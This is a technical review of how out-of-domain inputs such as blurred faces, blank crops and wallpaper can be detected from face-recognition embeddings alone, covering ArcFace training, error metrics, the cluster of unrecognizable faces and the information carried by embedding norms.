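# Detecting out-of-domain inputs from face-recognition embeddings

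## What counts as an input outside a face-recognition model's domain?

Face recognition uses software to identify whose face an image shows, or to check whether two images show the same person. Most current systems use a neural network to turn a small picture of a face into a list of numbers, often 512 long, called an *embedding*. The system then compares embeddings, which should point in nearly the same direction when the photographs show the same person, but not otherwise.

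A face-recognition network computes an embedding for any image of the right size, even if the image contains no face. A patch of wallpaper, an all-black square and a cartoon cat each yield 512 numbers, just as a passport photograph does. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reliable Face Recognition* (2020) gives the example of a network that confidently matches a texture-rich patch to the face of an old man. An operator who has only the embedding would want a warning that the input was out of domain. Before asking whether the embedding can provide that warning, we need to decide which inputs should trigger it, and some cases are less obvious than wallpaper.

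### From photograph to decision

A face detector, which is a separate network from the one that computes embeddings, processes each camera frame first. It returns boxes that probably contain faces. A landmark step then locates five points on each face (the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth), and an alignment step rotates, scales and crops the picture to put those points in standard positions. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which the crop measures 112 by 112 pixels and a network of 50 or 100 layers turns it into 512 numbers.

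A face-recognition system discards most of the original image. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026), a critique of the technology as a whole, follows a surveillance frame from about 2 million pixel values to a crop of 12,544 pixels, an embedding of 512 numbers, one similarity score and finally a yes or no. The embedding can reveal only what is kept in the step from crop to vector, which leaves about one number for every 25 pixels.

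Before comparing embeddings, the system divides each embedding $x$ by its length to get $f = x/\lVert x\rVert$, which lies on a sphere of radius one. The discarded length, called the *norm*, also carries some information, and several detectors use it. The match score for two images is the *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

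The next step depends on the task. In *verification*, a one-to-one comparison, the system checks a claimed identity. For example, it accepts a traveller as the holder of a passport if the score between the live picture and the passport picture reaches a threshold $\tau$. In *identification*, a one-to-many search, the system has no claimed identity to check, so it compares the *probe*, the image to be identified, with a *gallery* of enrolled people whose embeddings are $g_1, \dots, g_N$. If the highest score reaches $\tau$, the system returns the name of the person with that score; otherwise it returns "no match".

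Neither rule checks that the probe is a face. Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2021) note in *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* that when the detector's box contains no face, the recognizer still maps it to a known identity unless a later step, typically a threshold, intervenes. In a basic system, $\tau$ is therefore the only safeguard, and developers choose it to tell people apart, not to reject non-faces. A suitable threshold can also depend on how faces are detected and cropped. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026), an audit of overlap between training data and benchmarks, warns that its thresholds do not transfer to a different detector or crop size.

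### Why a new person is not a new kind of input

The embedding network learns from labelled photographs. MS1MV3, a widely used set, has about 5.2 million crops of 93,431 people, most of them celebrities whose pictures were on the web. During training the network has a temporary final layer that stores one direction for each person, the *class centre*. ArcFace, the training method of Deng, Guo and colleagues, minimizes the following loss for each crop:

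$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the angle between the crop's embedding and the centre of person $j$, and $y$ is the person in the crop. The scale $s$ is 64 and the margin $m$ is 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees.

The margin makes the training task artificially hard. Suppose an embedding lies 40 degrees from its own centre and 70 degrees from the only other centre. Without the margin, the fraction inside the logarithm is practically 1 and the loss is practically zero, so the network learns almost nothing more from the picture. The margin raises the 40 degrees to nearly 69 in the loss calculation. The fraction drops to about 0.8, and training keeps moving the embedding towards its centre. Over millions of crops, this gathers each person's pictures into a tight cluster and opens gaps between the clusters. The angle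 between an embedding and its own centre falls from around 90 degrees to around 30 during training.

The sum in the denominator runs only over the training identities. It has no term for "nobody" or "not a face", so the loss doesn't directly constrain where the model embeds a non-face.

After training, developers discard the final layer, including its centres, and keep only the part that computes embeddings. They can do this because their goal was to compare the faces of customers, travellers and suspects who appear nowhere in the training set, not to classify the celebrities in it. The embeddings do seem to work on new people. On IJB-C, a benchmark with 3,531 subjects, the best model of Deng, Guo and colleagues accepts 97.27% of same-person comparisons at a threshold that lets through one different-person comparison in 10,000. Such scores may be inflated because some people may appear in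 both the training set and the benchmark, so a fair test needs people the network did not train on. *Contamination at the Operating Point* puts this inflation at an order of magnitude at strict thresholds.

The standard machine-learning vocabulary doesn't fit face recognition well. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), divides *out-of-distribution* inputs into two kinds. A *semantic shift* introduces new classes, such as an aeroplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. A *covariate shift* changes how the input looks while the classes stay the same. The survey treats semantic shift as the main target of detection. But if each person is a class, almost every customer of a face-recognition company is a semantic shift, and a perfect detector would reject them all.

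The survey also has a definition that fits faces better: inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". By this definition, a face-recognition model's domain is every crop that shows a real person's face clearly enough to identify them, whoever they are. An input is outside the domain if it doesn't show a real person's face, or if it no longer has enough information to identify the person.

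The border of the domain is still not sharp. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) uses gradual changes in brightness to show that anyone who builds a test set has to make subjective choices about when an input becomes out-of-domain. It also distinguishes the domain of a task from the scope of a particular model. That distinction matters for faces because a good network may recognize a blurred face that a weaker one cannot.

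### Sorting the troublesome inputs

| Input | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Detector mistake or other non-face | Wallpaper, a shirt pattern | Out of domain |
| Blank or corrupt crop | An all-black square | Out of domain, unless enough of a face remains |
| Face degraded beyond recognition | Extreme motion blur | Out of domain, but the border is disputed |
| Drawing, painting or statue of a real person | A portrait of a celebrity | Disputed |
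| Animal face or invented character | A dog, a cartoon cat | Out of domain |
| Out-of-gallery person | A stranger at the door | In domain |
| Presented or manipulated image | A printed photo held up to the camera | Usually in domain; adversarial images are disputed |

Crops can be corrupted to different degrees because alignment fills in black wherever the face runs off the edge of the photograph. *Different Defects, Different Effects* (Dias, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) audits the MS1MV3 training set and accepts padding that doesn't cover the face. It counts a crop as defective if, for example, black covers at least 10% of the central facial region. By its criteria, 0.55% of the training images, or about 28,000 crops, are defective. A network trained on MS1MV3 has therefore seen some partly missing faces, which are different from crops with no face at all.

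Deng, Xiong and colleagues observe that a degraded image may contain enough information to show that there is a face but too little to show whose it is, however good the recognizer. They conjecture that the degradation moves such faces "out-of-domain", and they find that the embeddings form their own cluster. Researchers disagree about how degraded a face must be to count as out-of-domain. Dias and colleagues deliberately keep severely blurred and occluded faces as valid training data, whereas *DeepFace-EMD* (2021) applies the term out-of-distribution to occluded, distant and cropped faces generally. It cites a fall in verification accuracy from 99.38% to 81.12% when one of the faces is occluded. That loss is serious, but guessing would score about 50% on that benchmark, so many of the occluded faces must still be recognizable, and occlusion alone looks like the wrong criterion.

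*Accurately Classifying Out-Of-Distribution Data in Facial Recognition* (2024) uses the term more broadly, to include changes in lighting and demographic groups that the training data under-represents. Networks do make more errors on data unlike their training data, but a detector built on this definition would reject people whom the system ought to serve. It is safer to call such faces in domain but difficult. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make the related point that many detectors measure whether an input's features are atypical, which is not the same as whether the input comes from outside the domain. A face in a rare pose, for example, may well have atypical features and still be in domain.

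Drawings and statues are the most contested case. Li and colleagues class the change from natural images to cartoons as a covariate shift, which preserves the label, because a cartoon of a cat is still a cat. Dias and colleagues classify cartoons, drawings, paintings and statues as "invalid content". To find them, they asked BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, questions such as "Is this a painting?" They flagged an image only if BLIP's answers indicated both that it was not a photograph of a real person and that it belonged to one of the four categories. This flagged 0.98% of the images in MS1MV3, about 51,000, spread over 22.95% of the identities.

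Nearly a quarter of the people in a standard training set have at least one picture under their name that is probably not a photograph of a person. A painted portrait is in distribution, in the literal statistical sense, for a network trained on this set. Removing these pictures changed average accuracy on five benchmarks only from 97.20% to 97.23%, which is within the variation between training runs, but training reached the original accuracy in about a fifth fewer steps. Whether a portrait *should* match its sitter probably depends on the application. Someone searching a photo archive may want the match, but a border agency surely does not. A dog or an invented character is a simpler case because there is no human identity to find.

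A clear photo of someone who is not enrolled in the gallery is in domain. The model may produce an excellent embedding of it, even though the gallery contains no correct match. Telling enrolled people from unenrolled ones is a separate research problem that belongs to matching, and *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) addresses it. For example, the unenrolled identical twin of an enrolled person may well produce a false match, but an out-of-domain detector should not prevent it, because the twin's photo is also in domain. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial face-recognition software, runs a separate demonstration on twins, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*.

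The same reasoning covers most presented images. If a fraudster holds up a good print of an enrolled person's photograph, a high score is correct because the image does show that person's face. The problem is that the person is not there. NIST evaluates software that detects such attacks under face analysis, separately from recognition, as Biometric Update's *NIST unmasks results of presentation attack detection and image defect software testing* reports. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to fool a particular network, are harder to classify. They show a recognizable person, but their embeddings may match someone else's. Yang and colleagues class them as covariate shift, and *DeepFace-EMD* includes them among its out-of-distribution queries.

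### Working from the vector alone

An embedding-only detector may use the vector being tested and other stored vectors from the gallery, a set of reference faces, and perhaps a collection of known non-faces. It may also use the vector's norm if the system has kept it. It has no access to the pixels, the network's inner layers, or gradients, which measure how the output changes with small changes to the input or weights.

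Working only from embeddings rules out many general detection methods. ODIN, an early detector in the survey by Yang and colleagues, slightly perturbs the input image, so it needs both the image and the network. Other methods use statistics from intermediate layers or truncate those layers' activations. Even the simplest baseline, which takes the classifier's highest class probability as a sign of familiarity, needs the final layer that face-recognition developers discard. If a developer published the class centres, anyone could recompute the class scores from an embedding. For MS1MV3, that would mean storing about 48 million numbers, and a commercial vendor has little reason to release them.

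The restriction may sound arbitrary, but it follows from how organizations buy and run these systems. Vendors treat their networks as trade secrets. The interface that NIST prescribes for its one-to-one tests has one function that extracts features from an image and another that matches two of the resulting *templates*, the industry's word for stored face data. A buyer of closed software typically gets functions like these and no view of what lies beneath. Many operators also compute each template once, at enrolment, and work from the stored copy for years, during which the photograph may disappear. (Deleting it protects privacy less than one might hope. Deng, Guo and colleagues reconstruct recognizable faces from embeddings, though they need the network's gradients to do it.)

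Storing embeddings removes further evidence. If a system saves only rescaled vectors, their original norms can't be recovered. A template may also be an average. For videos, Deng, Guo and colleagues average the embeddings of all the frames, so a blank frame has no stored vector of its own. Reference data can be scarce too. The training set that *Contamination at the Operating Point* audited, WebFace42M, is no longer distributed, so anyone without a copy who wants to compare a suspicious vector with the network's training faces may have to use substitutes.

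### Counting the errors

Face recognition has two standard error rates. The *false match rate* (FMR) is the share of different-person comparisons that the system accepts, and the *false non-match rate* (FNMR) is the share of same-person comparisons that it rejects. Older papers call these FAR and FRR. Patrick Grother, who runs the NIST tests, explains in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that a single percentage cannot express accuracy. Both rates depend on the threshold, and raising it lowers the FMR but increases the FNMR.

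In identification, the size of the gallery also matters, so NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) gives the false positive rate of a search as a function of both the threshold and the number of people enrolled. With an FMR of one in 100,000 and a gallery of 10,000, a stranger has roughly a 10% chance of matching somebody if the comparisons are independent. Independence is doubtful for an image of wallpaper, because the same unusual embedding is compared with everyone in the gallery.

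The *AUROC* of an out-of-domain detector is the probability that it gives a random out-of-domain input a more suspicious score than a random in-domain one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The *FPR95* is the share of out-of-domain inputs it accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-domain inputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, reported an improvement in FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on ordinary image classification.

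In an invented example, a door camera delivers 20 crops of enrolled people and 4 crops of wallpaper. The system compares each of the 20 faces with that person's own enrolled picture, and one comparison falls below the threshold, so the FNMR is 1/20, or 5%. It also compares each face with 50 other people, making 1,000 comparisons, and two reach the threshold, so the FMR is 0.2%. The wallpaper crops would affect neither rate even if all four opened the door, because a comparison between wallpaper and a person is neither a same-person nor a different-person pair.

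Now suppose a detector gives the 20 faces suspicion scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and gives the four wallpaper crops 12.5, 18.5, 25 and 30. There are 80 ways to pair a wallpaper crop with a face, and the wallpaper has the higher score in 12 + 18 + 20 + 20 = 70 of them, so the AUROC is 0.875, which looks good. But to accept 95% of the faces, the detector must accept scores up to 19, which include two of the four wallpaper crops, so the FPR95 is 50%.

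Even a detector with a perfect FPR95 rejects one real face in 20 at that threshold. If one crop in 1,000 is a non-face, the operator turns away about 50 real people for each non-face rejected.

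## Where do blurred, blank and non-face images land among the embeddings?

Networks don't seem to send out-of-domain images to random points on the sphere, at least when the images are badly degraded faces. If they did send blank crops and wallpaper to random points, the match threshold would reject nearly all of them and nobody would need a separate detector. The random case is easy to calculate and gives a baseline.

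### If non-faces went to random directions

Let $f$ be the embedding of an enrolled face and $u$ a random direction in 512 dimensions, both of length one. If we rotate the axes so that $f$ lies along the first axis, the cosine between $f$ and $u$ is just $u_1$, the first coordinate of $u$. Its average is zero, because $u$ is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. The squares of the 512 coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so the average of $u_1^2$ is 1/512. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore

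$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{512}}\approx 0.044.$$

A threshold of 0.3 is 6.8 standard deviations above the average, and a random direction reaches it about twice in a trillion tries. In a search of a gallery of 10,000 people, the chance that any score reaches the threshold is at most about one in 50 million, and the best score would typically be about 0.17.

A cutoff of 0.3 is realistic. *Data Synthesis with Diverse Styles for Face Recognition via 3DMM-Guided Diffusion* (2025), which generates artificial training faces, uses it to filter out reference subjects who are too similar to one another.

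Real faces, however, are less spread out than random directions. *A secure and private ensemble matcher using multi-vault obfuscated templates* (2024) reports cosines between about −0.25 and 0.25 when it compares enrolled people with random outside faces, while nearly all cosines between random directions would be within 0.13 of zero. For different people from the same dataset, most cosines were between 0.2 and 0.4, so a threshold of 0.3 would accept some of these pairs as matches. Face embeddings evidently share part of their direction, and embeddings of other images might share a direction too.

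### Degraded faces gather in one place

*Probabilistic Face Embeddings* (2019) reported an early sign of such sharing. When it degraded photographs of different people step by step, the cosine similarity between their embeddings converged to 1.0. On another benchmark, the highest-scoring different-person pairs consisted entirely of low-quality images, while the lowest-scoring same-person pairs mostly combined a good image with a poor one.

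Deng, Xiong and colleagues blurred and covered photographs of eight celebrities and found that the embeddings moved to a common region, away from all eight people. One might expect each face to drift towards the nearest boundary between identities as it becomes unrecognizable, in which case the degraded images of two very different people would end up far apart.

For a larger test, they took 10,000 faces from DeepGlint, a face-recognition training set, and corrupted 1,000 of them at random with Gaussian blur, motion blur, lower resolution, rotation, affine distortion or occlusion. They then ran hierarchical clustering on the rescaled embeddings. This method starts with every image as its own cluster and merges the closest clusters until the remaining gaps are too large. It produced one cluster of unrecognizable faces that was more than 100 times larger than any other cluster.

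The cluster's size is less impressive than it sounds. In the 2021 version of the paper, Deng and colleagues explain that corrupting 10% of the images guarantees a cluster larger than any person's. The corruption did not guarantee that the damaged images would form one cluster, rather than six (one for each kind of damage) or a thousand.

They repeated this on naturally damaged images, using crops that a face detector had found in WIDER FACE, a collection of photographs for testing face detectors. The largest cluster was again at least 100 times as large as the others, and it held a visually mixed set of unrecognizable faces. They clustered this set with *single linkage*, which merges two clusters if any member of one is close enough to any member of the other. This can produce a long chain whose ends are far apart, so a cluster's size alone doesn't prove that its images are close together.

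The distances are better evidence. Deng and colleagues report an average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) of 0.39 for the DeepGlint cluster, 0.32 for WIDER FACE and 0.43 for a third dataset, FDDB. These correspond to cosines of roughly 0.6 to 0.7, whereas random directions would give about zero. The centres of the DeepGlint and WIDER FACE clusters each had a cosine of about 0.95 with the FDDB centre, so the cluster's location hardly depends on which dataset the bad photographs come from.

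Where these images land depends on the network. Deng and colleagues followed the cluster of unrecognizable images through ten training runs, an idea they took from work on out-of-distribution detection that includes *feature space singularity*, a distance-based method. The cluster appeared early, but its centre moved a long way before training ended. Throughout, the unrecognizable images were about as close to each other as photographs of one person are, and about as far from clear faces as different people's faces are from each other.

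A blurred probe is therefore unlikely to cause a false match in a gallery of clear portraits, because it will usually match nobody, including the right person. But if a blurred image gets into the gallery, blurred probes of strangers may match it.

### Scoring the distance from the cluster

Deng and colleagues turned the finding into an *embedding recognizability score*. They average the rescaled embeddings of many unrecognizable images and rescale the result to length one, which gives the centre $f_{UI}$. An embedding $f$ then has the score

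$$e = 1-\langle f_{UI}, f\rangle,$$

that is, one minus its cosine with the centre. A low score means that the image is close to the unrecognizable faces. The 2021 version caps the score at 1.

Suppose two unrecognizable images have the three-dimensional embeddings $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$. Their average is $(0.8, 0, 0)$, which scales to unit length to give the centre $(1, 0, 0)$. A blurred probe at $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$ has a cosine of 0.8 with the centre and a score of 0.2. A clear face at $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$ is perpendicular to the centre and scores 1.

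The system compares the score with a threshold $\gamma$, which Deng and colleagues set at 0.60. In verification, if either image scores below $\gamma$, the system answers "unsure" instead of "same" or "different", however high the match score is. In identification, it returns no match for a probe that scores below $\gamma$. For the blurred probe in the toy example, the system would answer "unsure" even when comparing it with an identical copy.

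The threshold of 0.60 was chosen using TinyFace, a set of very small faces, but the exact value doesn't seem critical. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8 all reduced the false non-match rate from 98% to between 58% and 59%.

### What the score does for recognition

The main tests used IJB-C at an FMR of one in 100,000. Deng and colleagues counted every unsure pair as a non-match, so a genuine pair with one unrecognizable image added to the FNMR. Rejecting more pairs can still lower the FNMR because the comparison holds the FMR fixed.

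Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test has 100,000 different-person pairs and allows one false match. Thirty of these pairs consist of two blurred images and score above 0.6, while the others score at most 0.35. Without the recognizability score, the match threshold has to be above 0.6, so a same-person pair that scores 0.5 fails. If the system uses the recognizability score to reject the thirty blurred pairs, the threshold can drop to 0.35 and the same-person pair passes. The system then rejects some same-person pairs because their images are poor, but it accepts many ordinary ones that it would otherwise have missed.

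| IJB-C test and network | FNMR without the score | FNMR with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single images, InsightFace model | 45.4% | 18.9% | 58% |
| Image sets, ResNet-64 with CosFace | 12.6% | 9.3% | 26% |
| Image sets, ResNet-101 with CosFace | 11.4% | 6.3% | 45% |
| Image sets, ResNet-101 with Sub-center ArcFace | 5.9% | 5.3% | 11% |

(CosFace and Sub-center ArcFace are training methods closely related to ArcFace, and the number after "ResNet" is the number of layers.)

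For image sets, such as the frames of a video, the system averages the embeddings, weighting each by the square of its score, and rejects none at this stage. A frame with a score of 0.2 therefore gets 4% of the weight of a frame with a score of 1. Deng and colleagues report a 24% improvement for sets, but none of the printed comparisons with plain averaging gives that number. The reductions in the table come from the error rates themselves and vary a lot by network, with the strongest network gaining the least.

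The single-image gain also depends heavily on the operating point. At an FMR of one in 1,000, the FNMR fell only from 7.1% to 6.7%, presumably because the looser limit already allowed the false matches from the blurred pairs. On YouTube Faces, where 99% of frames scored above 0.8, accuracy barely rose, from 96.62% to 96.64%.

The comparison with two other quality measures, SER-FIQ and FaceQnet, looks fair and may even favor them, because Deng and colleagues tried many thresholds for both and kept the best results, but took their own threshold from TinyFace. SER-FIQ, which runs each image through the network several times with random parts switched off, reached 20.2% in the single-image test, against 18.9% for the recognizability score. FaceQnet, a separate network that rates face quality, didn't improve on the baseline. The recognizability score needs neither the image nor a second pass through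 the network, so it meets the requirements for an embedding-only detector.

However, the 58% reduction is in recognition errors on a benchmark of faces, so it doesn't measure what share of out-of-domain inputs the score catches. Measuring that would take an AUROC or an FPR95 on labelled examples.

### Why one cluster?

Deng and colleagues reject the simplest explanation, that bad images cluster because they look alike, since the cluster mixes dark, blurred, covered and low-resolution faces. They note that degraded images from ImageNet, a collection of everyday objects, usually separate by type of damage.

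They conjecture that the cluster arises because face recognition is *fine-grained*, meaning it has to separate classes that differ only in small details, and damage moves an image much further than those details do. They found similar clusters in networks that re-identify pedestrians or retrieve clothes, which is suggestive. But the conjecture better explains why damaged images leave their own class than why they all end up in the same place. They also appeal to the geometry of high-dimensional spheres, but geometry alone surely can't be the answer, since unrelated directions in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

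*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that, in other kinds of network, outputs often approach a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best prediction a network could make without using the input. The paper reports the pattern on eight datasets, in both convolutional networks and transformers.

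Each layer of a network multiplies its input by learned weights and adds learned constants, called *biases*. Kang and colleagues found that when small image classifiers receive rotated or noisy images, the internal signal overlaps less with the directions that the weights amplify, so it shrinks from layer to layer. The biases don't shrink, so they eventually dominate the output.

In embeddings, this effect would cluster images that don't look alike. Suppose the biases always contribute $(1, 0, 0)$. Two clear faces add strong signals, giving the embeddings $(1, 10, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 10)$, which have a cosine of 0.01. If damage to the images shrinks those signals to a twentieth, the embeddings become $(1, 0.5, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 0.5)$, and the cosine rises to 0.8. The two people now look like the same person because their embeddings consist mostly of the constant bias contribution.

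Deng and colleagues say their cluster is unrelated to an older observation that poor images collapse towards the origin, because their embeddings all have length one. That doesn't follow if the mechanism above is right, because rescaling the embeddings would hide the shrinkage but they would still point in the direction of the constant.

This is probably the best available explanation, but it remains untested for identity embeddings. Kang and colleagues included a face dataset, UTKFace, but their network predicted a continuous quantity, not identity. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) accepts the convergence for high-dimensional inputs but argues that networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization layers can diverge instead. It describes convergence as more dangerous in some respects, because a plausible constant arouses less suspicion.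 For face recognition, convergence may be the safer behaviour, since an operator who has found the constant can store it and check for it.

Training data are another possible explanation. Deng and colleagues say they trained without unrecognizable faces, but large face datasets are rarely free of them, and MS1MV3 has thousands of defective crops. Some corrupt training images act as hubs that attract other inputs, which might help create a cluster or determine its position.

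### Does the cluster appear in other networks?

Deng and colleagues found similar clusters in several networks with different training methods, datasets and depths. Largely the same unrecognizable images appeared in each cluster. An operator can therefore reuse one collection of these images, but has to compute a new cluster centre for each network.

Chai, Ng and colleagues (2023) provide independent support in *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation*. They used two other networks, ResNet-50 and the much smaller MobileFaceNet, and built the centre from 11,707 nearly unrecognizable crops from pedestrian videos. The distances from this centre to the TinyFace images had two peaks, with a sizeable group of hard-to-recognize faces close to the centre.

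They tried to recover those faces with a training method that pushes hard faces away from the centre. Together with two other additions, this method raised the share of TinyFace probes whose top match was correct from 70.3% to 71.9% on MobileFaceNet. The gain is small, but it suggests that some of the faces near the centre still had usable information. A low score therefore partly reflects the limits of the network. Chai and colleagues also show some good-quality faces among those that earlier measures rate lowest, although they identify two rival measures as worse in this respect than the recognizability score.

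In *Boosting Unconstrained Face Recognition with Targeted Style Adversary*, Saadabadi, Malakshan and colleagues (2024) create harder training examples by giving clear faces the visual style of WIDER FACE crops. They use the centre of the unrecognizable cluster to penalize any example that comes too close to it, and they keep updating the centre because it moves during training. The paper is weaker evidence that the cluster exists, because they take its existence from the earlier papers and select its members by a different rule, the variance of the numbers in the embedding. They acknowledge that this rule puts some recognizable faces in the cluster.

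Some more recent work doesn't rely on the cluster. *TransFIRA* (2025) defines recognizability by how close an embedding is to its own person's class centre and how well the angle separates it from other classes. It reports nearly double the correlation with true recognizability. This may well be the better definition for telling blurred faces from clear ones, but it is harder to apply to wallpaper, which has no class of its own.

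### Do blank crops and non-faces join it?

There is much less evidence on this question. Deng and colleagues mention non-faces when they introduce their clustering data, but they describe the WIDER FACE cluster as containing only faces and give no separate result for non-faces. Their pedestrian experiment is more relevant because the dataset includes images labelled "junk" and "distractors", and the poor examples gathered in one cluster. However, results from pedestrian networks may not hold for face networks. A proper test should not be hard to arrange, because the IJB-B benchmark includes about 10,000 non-face images, according to Saadabadi and colleagues.

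A given network computes the same embedding for every all-black crop, because the pixels are identical, so any two have a cosine of exactly 1. If one gets into the gallery, every later black crop will match it perfectly. The mechanism Kang and colleagues propose suggests that this embedding might be near the unrecognizable cluster, because a blank image has no detail to produce a strong signal. An operator can check by embedding one black square and computing its score.

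The result for wallpaper is harder to predict, because a strong texture may activate the same filters that respond to hair, wrinkles or the edge of an eye. If it does, the signal might not shrink at all. Kang and colleagues' experiments offer little guidance because they changed how objects looked but mostly kept objects that had a correct label.

### What the score misses

The score measures an embedding's distance from a single centre, so it misses every out-of-domain input that lands elsewhere. With $\gamma = 0.60$, it rejects only embeddings whose cosine with the centre is above 0.4. That region covers about two parts in $10^{21}$ of the sphere's surface, so a non-face will land there only if something about the network maps it there. A non-face embedded in a random direction would score about 1, the same as a good portrait.

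The match threshold catches inputs whose embeddings point in random directions. The more worrying input is far from the centre and close to an enrolled person. A clear face's embedding is roughly perpendicular to the centre. If the enrolled person's embedding is exactly perpendicular, an input with cosine $s$ to that person can have a cosine of at most $\sqrt{1-s^2}$ with the centre. For $s = 0.92$ this limit is 0.39, so the input's recognizability score is at least 0.61 and it passes instead of counting as unsure, even if it isn't a face.

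## What do an embedding's length and a learned confidence score reveal?

An input whose embedding lies close to an enrolled person's and far from those of unrecognizable faces looks normal if the operator checks only its direction. Before rescaling, the embedding also has a length, which the match score ignores. If out-of-domain inputs had short embeddings, an operator could reject them with one comparison per image. The theoretical reason to expect short embeddings is decent for badly degraded faces but much weaker for wallpaper.

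### Length under a plain softmax loss

Early face-recognition networks learned with the ordinary *softmax* loss, which has no margin and doesn't rescale the embedding. For each training person $j$, the final layer computes a score, or *logit*, from the embedding $x$ and a stored vector $w_j$. Apart from a constant that the layer may add, the logit is

$$z_j = w_j^\top x = \lVert w_j\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\cos\theta_j.$$

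To isolate the effect of the norm, suppose every $w_j$ has length one, and write $r$ for $\lVert x\rVert$. The loss for an image of person $y$ is then

$$L=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{\,r(\cos\theta_j-\cos\theta_y)}\Big).$$

A longer embedding lowers the loss if it is closer in angle to its own person than to anyone else, because every exponent in the loss is then negative. If somebody else is closer, a longer embedding can raise the loss.

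Training tends to lengthen the embeddings of easy images and shorten those of confusing ones, because of how length affects the loss. In an invented case with two people, a clear photograph has a cosine of 0.7 with the right person and 0.2 with the wrong one. Lengthening its embedding from 1 to 10 cuts the loss from 0.47 to 0.007. A blurred photograph has a cosine of 0.2 with the right person and 0.3 with the wrong one, and the same lengthening raises its loss from 0.74 to 1.31.

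The effect is hard to see in practice. In *MagFace*, Meng, Zhao and colleagues plotted 512 training images from a softmax network and found that an image's loss was almost independent of its norm. Saturation may be part of the reason. The clear photograph in the example already has a loss near zero at a norm of 10, so lengthening its embedding further barely reduces the loss.

### Why length can matter after rescaling

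ArcFace divides the embedding by its length before computing the loss. Doubling the length leaves the loss exactly the same, so the gradient has no component along the embedding. *PACE* (2026) writes out the gradient for losses of this kind:

$$\nabla_x L=\frac{1}{r}\,(I-ff^\top)\,\nabla_f L,$$

where $f$ is the rescaled embedding and the matrix $I-ff^\top$ removes whatever points along $f$. With the plain dot product, by contrast, the gradient can adjust both direction and length, as *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) points out.

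The norm of an ArcFace embedding may be informative even though the training loss does not depend on it. *von Mises-Fisher Loss* (2021) compared classifiers and found that the norm separated correct from incorrect predictions better in a network trained with a cosine loss, which also does not depend on the norm, than in one trained with plain softmax.

According to the paper, an ambiguous image is pulled towards several classes at once, and if these pulls roughly cancel, its embedding ends up near the origin. The network can't set length separately, because the same weights produce both length and direction. Suppose three features of an image each contribute a vector of length 3. In a clear face, all three point towards the same person and their sum has length 9, while in an ambiguous face they point in three perpendicular directions and their sum has length 5.2. The shrinking signal that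 Kang and colleagues observed in other image networks would shorten embeddings more directly. If damage turns $(1, 10, 0)$ into $(1, 0.5, 0)$, the length falls from about 10 to 1.1.

There is also an effect in the other direction. Because the gradient is perpendicular to the embedding, Pythagoras gives the length after a training step of size $\gamma$:

$$\lVert x'\rVert^2=\lVert x\rVert^2+\gamma^2\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert^2.$$

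*On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) uses this to prove that a step can only lengthen the embedding. Hard images have larger gradients, so they might end up with *longer* vectors. (The proof moves the embedding itself, whereas real training moves shared weights and usually also shrinks them a little at each step, so real embeddings can get shorter.)

Meng and colleagues' ArcFace plot is consistent with this worry. The embeddings of easy training images varied widely in length, while those of the hardest images had a higher minimum length. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the fixed margin, which they say forces the embeddings of hard images to be long enough to fit inside the allowed region. Their explanation is hard to follow, because ArcFace's margin depends only on the angle.

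Theory doesn't settle the sign, but the norm has proved useful on new photographs. In *ScaleFace*, Kail, Fedyanin and colleagues (2022) rejected up to half of the image pairs in IJB-C and averaged the share of the remaining same-person pairs that were accepted. At an FMR of one in 10,000, the average was 0.81 when they rejected pairs at random and 0.91 when they used the norms of ordinary ArcFace embeddings.

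### MagFace and AdaFace

Meng and colleagues designed MagFace to tie the length to recognizability explicitly. With $a=\lVert x\rVert$, the loss for one image is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m(a))}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m(a))}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}+\lambda_g\,g(a).$$

The first term is ArcFace's loss, except that the margin $m(a)$ grows linearly with the length instead of staying constant. Meng and colleagues bound the length between 10 and 110. The second term, the *regularizer*, has weight $\lambda_g$ and falls as the length grows. *Learning to Attract and Repel* (Belabbaci, Wani and Terhörst, 2026) gives the regularizer as $g(a)=1/a+a/u^2$, where $u$ is the upper bound. Its slope, $-1/a^2+1/u^2$, is negative until $a$ reaches $u$.

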